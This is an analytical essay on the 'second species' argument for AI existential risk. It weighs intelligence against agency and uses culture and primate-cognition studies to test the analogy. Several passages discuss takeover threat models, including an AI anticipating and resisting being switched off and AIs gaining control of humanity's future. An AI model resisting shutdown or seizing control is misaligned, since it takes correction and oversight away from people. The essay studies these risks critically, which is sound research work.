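# Intelligence versus agency: does a more intelligent species threaten less capable ones?

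## What does the argument say?

The second species argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans could displace them, by analogy with what humans have done to other species. Humans decide what happens to forests, rivers and the animals that live in them, and no other animal has comparable control over humans. Proponents attribute this to human intelligence, and infer that something more intelligent would gain the same control over people. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the argument in 2020. A year earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had called much the same worry the gorilla problem.

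The argument often appears as a single sentence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, assumes that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, records AI as humanity's successor species in seven chains from six speakers. The reasoning there is slightly different, in that humans first lose any role that only they can fill and then lose their position. These short versions don't separate the ability to understand the world from the ability to act on it together, though a species might have very different amounts of each.

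### The words it needs

*Intelligence* here means the ability to understand, learn and solve problems across many domains. Someone who moves abroad and within a few months can follow the language, the bus network and the tax forms is highly intelligent in this sense. The definition leaves out success in getting one's way, though some prominent writers include it. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that his field settled early on counting a machine as intelligent insofar as its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. If the word means that, a more intelligent machine gets its way more often almost by definition, which leaves little to investigate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning,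 learning, communicating and remembering, and expressly leaves out "achieving objectives". This leaves open, as a definition should, whether more intelligent minds tend to get their way.

*Agency* is the capacity to form or adopt goals, plan, and act on the world to achieve them. Carlsmith's example is a traveller who wants to get to New York and so buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack, none of which takes much intelligence. Planning involves both intelligence and agency, since skill at it is part of intelligence, while making plans and carrying them out is agency. *Collective agency* is the capacity of a group to act together towards goals, and it can be much greater or much smaller than that of the members. For example, a crew of movers can get a piano down a stairwell when none of them could do it alone, but ten capable people on a committee may fail to agree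 on a meeting date. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, likewise treats action, by individuals or groups, as one of the ways humans solve problems.

*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, by whatever means. A householder with enough savings to mend the roof, hire a lawyer or move to another town has more power than a neighbour who can do only one of these. *Control* is narrower, and means having the final say when one's wishes conflict with another party's. A teenager may understand computers far better than her parents do, but they have control if they can cut off the internet and she cannot stop them. A *threat* is a real prospect of serious harm, whether or not anyone intends it. A lorry reversing towards children is a threat to them even if the driver wishes them well.

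### The argument, premise by premise

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set the argument out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the consequences of AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects. In paraphrase, the premises are these:

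1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. This combines an observation with an explanation. The observation is that when humans and animals want the same land, humans tend to get it; the explanation is that humans are cognitively more capable.
2. So if another "species" appears whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans, humans will lose control over the future, and most of the future's value will go with it.
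3. AI will take over from humans as the species with the greatest cognitive abilities.

The observation about land is easy to accept. The argument depends mostly on the explanation for it and on a second premise, which combines two steps. It generalizes from the cause of one species' rise to a rule for any species, then infers that if humans lose control, the future loses its value. The latter step depends on what the new species wants, and none of the three premises mentions its goals.

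Grace, Young and Hart raise several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. Human dominance may come more from storing and sharing knowledge through culture and artifacts than from individual minds. "Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term. A calculator does sums better than any human without dominating anyone, so anyone making the argument has to specify which abilities count. Russell's testimony contains a sharper case of the same difficulty, in which a large lead on one measure can hide a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player turned out to be beatable by an average player who adopts an unusual but legal style.

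Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, reworded the premises in the same month that the wiki page was last revised. They attribute human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", where the wiki page has only cognitive abilities. They conclude that AI will dominate humans, but make no claim about the value of the future. They also add an objection about what domination involves, noting that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. The new wording makes the argument easier to defend as history, since humans clearly coordinate well, but it also requires AI to be better than humans at working together as well as at thinking.

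Grace and Young list the second species argument separately from nine others. In one of those, people build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make the goals compatible with human welfare, and lose out because the systems are more competent. Another compares humanity to a child monarch, who has official power but cannot use it well among much more capable advisers. The second species argument rests on the comparison with animals and has no premise about bad goals or about people handing over decisions.

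### Versions by Bostrom, Russell, Ngo and Carlsmith

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an evolutionary version of the argument in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are similar, though Witten's is a little larger and may be wired differently. Only about 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom concluded that relatively minor changes must account for the difference between using broken-off branches and building intercontinental missiles. A further change to whatever does the thinking could therefore also have enormous consequences. He added that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi and his kind depends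 more on people than on apes.

Bostrom used the same comparison against the suggestion that people could switch a dangerous machine off. Humans have an off switch too, he said, miming a choke, and the chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to use it. In his account, they failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligence (a mind much more intelligent than any human) would do better. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, had put an earlier form of this to an interviewer, asking whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance if every human had a little switch at the back of the neck. He added there that the machine would take precautions if it did not want people to switch it off. This condition matters because a machine needs intelligence to foresee being switched off, but to act against it, the machine also needs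 agency, meaning a goal and the capacity to act. Russell, in *Scientific American*, makes the point about intelligence when he complains that people propose the off switch as if such machines would be too stupid to think of it.

Russell's own version comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and today gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell does not assume that the answer is no. In his Senate testimony, he framed his research in terms of power rather than intelligence, as the problem of how people can keep power,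 forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Transpolitica attributes human safety from gorillas, elephants and tigers to technology, strength of numbers and cunning, of which only cunning belongs to a single mind.

Ngo's version makes more of the steps explicit. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, wrote that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that this is how they control the world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board.) AIs will eventually become better at the tasks by which humans hold that control, and if they do not want to obey, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He broke this into four claims, each of which he thought had a significant chance of coming true unless people made a concerted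 effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion to the same report, Ngo ranked his confidence in the four claims, taking each as conditional on the ones before it: P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1). He was surer that AIs would be highly intelligent, and that intelligent agents with conflicting goals would take control, than that intelligent AIs would be agents with large goals in the first place. The probability that all four claims hold is the product of these terms, so it cannot be higher than P(2 | 1), the term for agency. Ngo's reason for doubting this claim most bears directly on the comparison with animals. He argued that human success took a "relentless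 drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence, and that intelligence without the drive would have got humans nowhere.

Carlsmith has stated the argument twice, with caveats both times. In the 2021 report he called it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He thought it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will be able to shape many aspects of how they build and empower AI, though whether they will do so well enough is a further question. In a 2024 essay he reduced the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary". He described this as very far from airtight logic and compared it to news of approaching aliens, except that "we get to build the aliens".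 This version is openly an intuition pump, but its premise already makes AGIs more powerful than humans, so it assumes the most disputed step, from intelligence to power.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the simple version of the argument: humans are weaker than many animals but became dominant through their cognitive abilities, and the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends on humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI could cooperate with an unlimited number of other AIs, forming a collective intelligence far beyond any human collaboration, and compares AIs to an invasive species. On this view, such a group could be formidable even if no single AI were much cleverer than a person.

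### A version in two steps

These versions disagree about what made humans powerful. Some credit thinking, some credit thinking and coordination, and Ngo adds drive. One way to organize these differences is to split the argument by time.

1. In the short run, the species with more collective agency threatens the others. What counts is how well its members can act together towards goals now, wherever that capacity came from.
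2. Over time, intelligence raises agency. A species that can learn and solve problems can apply this to its own limitations, and find better tools, plans and ways of organising.

If both steps hold, a more intelligent species is a growing threat to less intelligent ones even if it is harmless today.

This two-step version is a reconstruction. None of the sources above puts it in these words, though several come close to one half of it. De Angelis (2019), in *Future Threats*, a piece for the defence institute RUSI, asked experts from several disciplines whether machines threaten the future through their potential for agency rather than intelligence. *Modelling the Threat from AI* contends that the nearer danger is digital systems with strong agency but without high intelligence, and points out that bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before cognition evolved. That supports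 the short-run step but not the long-run one, since on this account agency can grow without intelligence. On the long run, Bostrom said in his talk that if the Earth were one year old, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have begun two seconds ago. Industry has thus existed for about 1/300 of the species' history, which looks like a long delay between having human minds and having human power over the planet. But Bostrom used the figure to show how unusual the present is, and it does not show that intelligence ended the delay.

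The short-run step relies on intelligence and agency being logically independent, and the long-run step relies on their being correlated. A commenter on the LessWrong post *gpt as an intelligence forklift* made both claims in response to a reader who had said that the two are independent. The commenter argued that they are logically independent, because a thing can have much of one and little of the other without contradiction, but that they are still correlated.

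On the simple version, the more intelligent a species is, the more of a threat it poses. The two-step version gives different answers in two kinds of case. First, an intelligent species with little agency is harmless for now. Carlsmith remarks that a single human, without help or education, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments; scattered humans like that would be intelligent but threaten almost nobody. Second, a less intelligent species whose members act together well can be dangerous to a more intelligent one, as a colony of social insects may be to a larger animal that stumbles into it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant AI system that only answers questions is a smaller immediate threat than a crowd of mediocre ones that pursue goals together, but the brilliant system should be monitored for growing agency.

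The two-step version also seems to explain why elephants don't threaten moths despite being cleverer, since elephants do not act together on a large enough scale. But elephants have been cleverer than moths for a very long time, and the second step gives a reason to expect that their agency would have grown. Either it has not grown enough to threaten moths, or intelligence raises agency only under certain conditions, perhaps above some threshold. Without such conditions, or some idea of how fast agency grows, the second step is hard to test, because a defender can say of any harmless clever species that its agency has not grown enough yet.

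### Where it could fail

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short online essay, finds the comparison with chimpanzees "pretty compelling" before starting to question it, and that is a reasonable order to go in. The argument can break at any of these points:

1. Intelligence and agency may not come apart in practice, and then the two steps collapse into one. Or they may have so little to do with each other that more intelligence never brings more agency.
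2. Culture and cooperation may explain human dominance better than intelligence does, in which case a more intelligent newcomer without them would not repeat it.
3. Human dominance may have done other species less harm, or harm of a different kind, than the analogy needs. Carlsmith notes that human control over other species still has limits.
4. Humans may be an exception. If smarter animals do not generally dominate less smart ones, the rule in the argument's second premise rests on a single case.
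5. Among humans, power may go mostly to people with allies, money or office, whether or not they are the cleverest.
6. Greater intelligence may not turn into control over time. Some tasks leave little room to outdo the best humans, and a society can refuse to let an actor own property, sign contracts or run machines.
7. AI systems may remain tools with little agency of their own, or may act together badly, however intelligent each of them becomes.
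8. A more powerful species may have no reason to harm a weaker one. Some critics hold that AI would lack any drive to dominate, and humans will have a hand in choosing its goals, as no gorilla ever had in choosing theirs.

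## Can intelligence and agency come apart?

Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that it can be expected to achieve its objectives. We can use the details of a well-known, related mathematical definition to check how close the step from intelligence to power comes to being circular.

### Intelligence as success at goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. The common elements were an individual interacting with an environment, some idea of success in that environment, and enough learning to cope with situations that nobody could have foreseen. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

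They then turned this into mathematics. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a player who keeps count will notice and switch. An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment of this general kind:

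Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
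- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so performance in an environment ten bits more complex counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

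Simple environments count most because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that follows this principle should do well on average under the weighting. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the score can't be calculated exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness therefore looked for a version that could serve as a practical test.

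Defining intelligence as being good at achieving goals weakens the second species argument, because that is very close to the definition of power. "Intelligence brings power" then comes close to saying that whatever is good at getting results is good at getting results. The historical claim becomes that humans came to control the planet by being good at achieving their goals, which is hard to dispute but explains nothing. Elephants and moths couldn't count as evidence against the argument either, because a defender could always say that the elephants were less intelligent than they had seemed.

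Anyone who argues from this definition still has to show that AI will be more intelligent than humans in this sense, and a high score in a mathematics exam does not establish that. It is easy to make the mistake of collecting evidence that a system solves hard problems and then drawing a conclusion that requires the system to get its way. One way to avoid this is to use a separate word for the dangerous property. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), whose subtitle includes the term "power-intelligence", argues that the usual concept of AGI may fit badly with the systems that pose existential risks. A separate term helps to distinguish the two ideas, but someone still has to show that a system good at solving problems would also have the dangerous property.

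Even on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, the claim isn't quite true by definition, because Υ covers every computable environment and humans and their rivals share only one. An agent could do very well among people and barely raise its score, since the human world is presumably very complex and so has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter also distinguish acting intelligently from succeeding. In one of their examples, a stranger hands you a $10 note each time you say "yes", and by the thirteenth note "yes" is plainly the intelligent answer. Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say it again. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

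Critics have also attacked the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more damaging objection, that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. For any environment, one can choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance there. Choosing a machine that makes the human world dominate the sum would produce a measure very much like power in the human world, and the claim would be circular again.

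A narrower definition of intelligence avoids most of this problem. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. A test of that might ask which letter continues the series a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Researchers can then check whether people who answer such questions quickly also end up with more money, allies or votes, and the answer could be no. Legg and Hutter object, fairly, that Terman only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". But a slightly vague definition that leaves the question open is more useful here than a precise one that mostly answers it in advance.

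They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly, whichever abilities those are in a given creature. Defining it by the abilities themselves instead keeps cause and effect separate. Some circularity may remain, because learning is one of those abilities. H. Woodrow, whom Legg and Hutter quote, called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". If agency is among the capacities a mind can acquire, that definition already includes part of the long-run step, in which intelligence raises agency over time. But it doesn't settle which capacities a mind will acquire. For example, a talent for learning languages doesn't give someone hands or the right to own land.

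### Five dimensions of agency

With success taken out of intelligence, much of what remains belongs to agency, and agency is not a single quantity either. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, breaks it down into five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is a tendency to seek out or maintain certain states across many situations. Bacteria have a little of it, since they reliably avoid noxious stimuli. A system has much more if it works out which outcomes its actions would have and how good those outcomes are, instead of repeating whatever paid off before.
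- *Autonomy* is functioning without someone else's intervention. A television waits for a person to switch it on, but a cat starts things by itself. Autonomy is higher if behaviour comes from learning and not from a built-in programme.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without a go-between.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over time, and the further ahead a system can do this, the higher it scores.
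- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung's proposal is that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

Dung argues that every other dimension presupposes some minimal goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random might start by itself and knock things over, but he would not call it an agent. Apart from this, he holds that any combination of high and low scores is conceivable. Applying his account to four cases gives roughly the following profiles:

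| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | minimal | minimal | minimal | none | none |
| Game-playing AI in a virtual world | minimal | minimal or more | low | minimal | open question |
| Language model without tools | minimal | none | none | very limited | open question |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | high | high | none | high | high |

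The person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores far higher than the bacterium on four dimensions but lower on efficacy. Dung counts one system as more agentic overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The locked-in person is therefore more agentic than the language model, but neither the person nor the bacterium is more agentic than the other. Any claim that AI is "becoming more agentic" needs to be checked the same way, since a system might get better at planning while people allow it to do less on its own.

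Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, reject the idea that agency lies on a scale. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people confer on something in a particular setting, rather than a property an AI model has, and that observers can differ about it. In one study they cite, some people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and they call talk of AI's "increasing agency" nonsensical. They also suspect a motive for such talk, since a company can more easily shift the blame for what its model does if the public comes to see the model as an agent.

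The point about blame seems right whether or not agency is measurable, but the stronger claim seems wrong for judging a threat. If a program left running overnight keeps finding ways around the obstacles to its task, it does so whether or not the people in the office consider it an agent. Yet Timaite and Castelle are right that setting matters. A model's efficacy depends on which accounts and machines people connect it to, so a score for the model alone leaves out part of what determines its agency. Social status also affects what an actor can get done, since a bank will open an account only for someone it recognizes as able to hold one.

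### Skill with little agency

Dung points out that it doesn't help to describe a pocket calculator as wanting correct answers. The calculator does not seek out or maintain any state. If someone removes the battery halfway through a sum, it makes no attempt to finish. But the calculator is weak evidence about intelligence, because its skill covers only one domain. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has the same weakness. *Agency in Humans and AI* mentions it as a system that people do not usually count as an agent, because it takes no actions beyond prediction.

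A question-answering language model is a better test. It can explain a tax rule, find an error in a proof and translate a poem, a wide enough range to count as intelligent on the narrower definition. But without added tools it waits for a prompt, produces text and stops. Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent with no objective to apply its intelligence to, but thought its intelligence would then be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". *Measuring Intelligence through Games* questions whether intelligence requires goals, and language models seem to support that doubt. Anyone can observe such a model's intelligence by asking it a hard question, and the answer has practical consequences when someone acts on it.

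A system like this can still be part of a threat. Dung notes that people could use systems without autonomy or efficacy to suppress or kill others, or that such a system might do great harm by deceiving the people who rely on it. He adds that it might find ways to become more autonomous over time, and the long-run step depends on this last possibility. An intelligent model can also become an agent in a more ordinary way, when developers give it goals, tools and permission to act. They do this because an intelligent system is worth more if it can carry out a job as well as describe it. In that case intelligence leads to agency through the developers' decisions, and they could have chosen differently.

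### Agency with little intelligence

Agency without much intelligence is older and much more common than the reverse. *Agency in Humans and AI* describes how the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, can still swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a good spot on a reef to anchor itself. Slime mould has no brain, but it has found solutions to a notoriously difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number by flying past the objects in a way that makes counting easy.

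Ali Hossaini of King's College London took part in the discussion of the same question that De Angelis published in 2019. His *Modelling the Threat from AI* uses the slime mould and the bees to argue that agency without high intelligence is the nearer danger. In his view, intelligence does not in itself motivate anything, so accounts of a superintelligence throwing off human control don't explain how it would come to want that. Living things want to survive because of how they are made. A cell captures energy from its surroundings, rebuilds itself and reproduces, and anything that failed to do so would have died out. Many bacteria can do all this on their own, but a virus is inert outside the cells it infects.

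A machine could in principle have the same organization. Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by the limits of its body and senses. If such a machine could also fuel itself and produce its own replacements, he thinks it might spread like zebra mussels or smallpox, even with very little intelligence. He calls such machines "biodigital agents". He therefore proposes engineering standards that restrict machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital networks to look for unexplained activity. If something did get loose, authorities would contain it with methods from epidemiology.

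The biological half of this argument is convincing. As Hossaini says, bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do, and they do it without understanding anything. The half about machines has less support. His robot did not build copies of itself, and he suggests checking whether biodigital agents already live on the internet but gives no evidence that they do. He also claims that one danger is nearer than another without estimating when either would arrive. Finally, he means something stronger by agency than most people do. A program that trades shares on a user's instructions would not count, because its goal came from outside and it does not maintain itself. It could still lose the user's savings, or do more harm if it had access to something more important than a brokerage account.

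Disease is also a problem for the short-run step, which attributes threats to collective agency. Bacteria mostly harm people as a side effect of feeding and multiplying, and their numbers and fast reproduction can be enough to cause an epidemic without their working towards a common goal. The short-run step therefore holds only if collective agency is treated as one important source of threat, rather than the source of every threat.

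### Learning by acting

Even if intelligence and agency can exist apart, they often occur together. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, offer an explanation in *Agency in Humans and AI*, updated in July 2026. They argue that acting is one of the main ways of learning. An agent expects some result when it acts, and if the result is different, it learns that its picture of the world was wrong. In nature, very simple agents had to solve the problems of surviving and reproducing, and acting gave them the feedback to solve more problems. Chai and Railton therefore think that intelligence and agency had to evolve together.

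They list seven capacities that make up an agent's profile: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of this independently. The list overlaps with Dung's five dimensions but includes learning as a separate item. Their main artificial example is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. According to its developers, it improved as they removed human input. Greater freedom to act gave it more feedback, which deepened its learning.

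Chai and Railton explain how agency raises intelligence, while the long-run step of the two-step argument depends on intelligence raising agency. The two could reinforce each other, in which case a species or machine with a small lead in both might pull further ahead. But AlphaZero also suggests a limit, because it acted only on a board. It became very good at chess and Go without gaining any ability to do things elsewhere, such as open a bank account. How much an agent can learn by acting, and what it can do as a result, depend on where it can act.

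### Pseudo-agents

Even a system with goals and the means to act may not try very hard to extend its agency. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from a utility maximizer, which always does whatever it believes will best satisfy a fixed set of preferences. A maximizer has a reason to want control over nearly everything, since almost any resource could help. In her example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They may well fight over the energy needed to paint and cut, even though everything could be a red cube.

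Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for machines that make a goal more likely in many circumstances but, unlike maximizers, don't take every opportunity to pursue it. No physical system can do all the calculation that true maximizing requires, so humans are pseudo-agents too, and the differences are a matter of degree. If the goal is to keep a room at 68 degrees, a thermostat is at one end of the range. A system that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire is much further along.

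A "weak pseudo-agent" is less like a maximizer than a human is, but still useful. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house every day, but it would not search for surprising new ways to do so. Unless some of its rules happened to make it alter itself, nothing would push it to become more single-minded. Grace also thinks the market may want such machines. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules predictably to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may likewise decide that a more relentless machine isn't worth its side effects.

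Grace's argument doesn't establish that AI systems will stay this way. She says that goal-directedness is valuable because it saves people the trouble of deciding what to do next, so a machine saves more labour as it takes over more of these decisions. She also thinks that humans are already alarmingly like maximizers, even though they may not be very far along the spectrum. A species could displace others by seizing enough of the important opportunities, even if it didn't seize every opportunity it had.

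### Which combinations the argument needs

The short-run step holds only if intelligence without much agency is fairly harmless and agency can be dangerous without great intelligence. The question-answering model supports the first claim, as long as the people using it are harmless too. Disease and invasive species are good evidence for the second. But the step is a comparison of how well whole groups act together, which can't be determined from the intelligence and agency of a single member.

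The long-run step must also show that the combination of high intelligence and low agency is unstable. Dung's dimensions of agency suggest why this is easier to believe of animals than of machines. He points out that every living thing has at least minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, and that only planning and intentionality require some intelligence. A clever animal therefore starts with a body, a will to live and the ability to act, and its intelligence only has to improve how it uses them. An AI system can be very intelligent and lack any of the three. For the step to apply to such a system, either people must supply what is missing, or the system must already have enough of a goal, and enough access to the world, to acquire the rest.

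## Did intelligence make humans dominant, or did culture and cooperation?

The second species argument attributes human dominance to superior cognitive abilities, which most people picture as better individual brains. The main rival explanation is cumulative culture and cooperation in very large groups. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. In this view, a person's brain matters mostly because it can learn what others have already worked out.

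The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarizes some of his evidence. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory and reaction time, and at certain games in which the best strategy is to choose at random. Most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but few would have invented the numerals. European explorers repeatedly died in places where hunter-gatherers lived, unless the locals taught them how to survive. The explorers were presumably about as intelligent as the locals, so they died because they lacked local knowledge.

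### A Stone Age genius and an average American

Grace illustrates the same idea with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can order furniture, electronics, and drinks from across the oceans. The intelligence that produced much of what Bob enjoys belonged to Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has far better means of coordinating with others, such as banks and instant messaging, while Alice has perhaps an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace describes what human-level intelligence achieves by itself as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

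This is good evidence that a difference in culture can outweigh a difference in intelligence between two people. It is weaker evidence about species, because Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain. A chimpanzee in Bob's house would have access to the same banks and telephones but could do very little with them.

In a passage from *Better without AI*, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. Another reader in that discussion estimated that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago, the first known city about 9,000 years ago and writing perhaps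 5,000 years ago. On those dates, about 94% of the species' history had passed before anyone farmed. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) likewise places the great leap in understanding long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and attributes it to cultural evolution as much as to biology.

Chapman probably exaggerates how weak early humans were. They already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they learned from one another, and they may have helped drive large animals extinct long before farming. But he is right that the human brain, which stayed much the same, can't by itself explain why human power rose so steeply in the last few thousand years. It could still have been necessary for that rise.

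The delay is less of a problem for the two-step version of the argument, in which intelligence raises agency over time. It would do so through culture. But if the process can take 100,000 years or more, knowing that a species is intelligent is little help in predicting when it will become dangerous.

### Toddlers against apes

If humans have better all-round brains, young children should outperform apes on most kinds of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, young children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been using language for about a year but had no schooling. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up in close contact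 with people.

Each child and ape did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and included tracking a hidden reward while someone moved it, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The other six concerned other minds. For example, the experimenter might demonstrate how to solve a problem, look towards something to see whether the subject followed her gaze, or try and fail to do something, leaving the subject to work out what she intended.

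| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and at adding quantities, while the children were better at several tasks that required judging a cause before acting. The children also did better on five of the six social tasks. This pattern fits the cultural explanation much better than the idea of a uniform advantage.

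The tie in physical tasks is limited evidence. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growing to do. The tie shows that toddlers start without a large lead, but adults might gain one from brain growth as well as from culture. The battery may also be too coarse to detect real differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of the apes. The gap in social tasks is harder to explain away because it is so wide, although the experimenter was always human, which may have made her signals easier for children to read.

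### The three-stage puzzle box

In cumulative culture, each discovery builds on an earlier one. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that tested animals and children with a puzzle box that had this structure. Sliding a door gave access to a modest reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children. The researchers gave the box to whole groups so that solutions could spread.

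| Group | Number tested | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 or 3 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4 | 35 | 2.5 hours per group | 19 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours per group | 5 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 22 in one year, 18 the next | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The children treated solving the box as a joint activity. The researchers counted 23 clear cases of one child teaching another, always using words, as in "push that button there". Children also gave 215 of their rewards to other children, whereas no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave anything away. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had been given rewards by others or had mostly copied what they saw others do. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had none of these advantages.

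Dean and colleagues also tested other explanations for the animals' failure. Theft might discourage animals from solving the box, dominant animals might monopolize it, the group might ignore low-ranking inventors, or animals might settle for the first reward. They found little evidence for any of these. In a second experiment, trained female chimpanzees demonstrated all three stages to their groups, but this did not help much.

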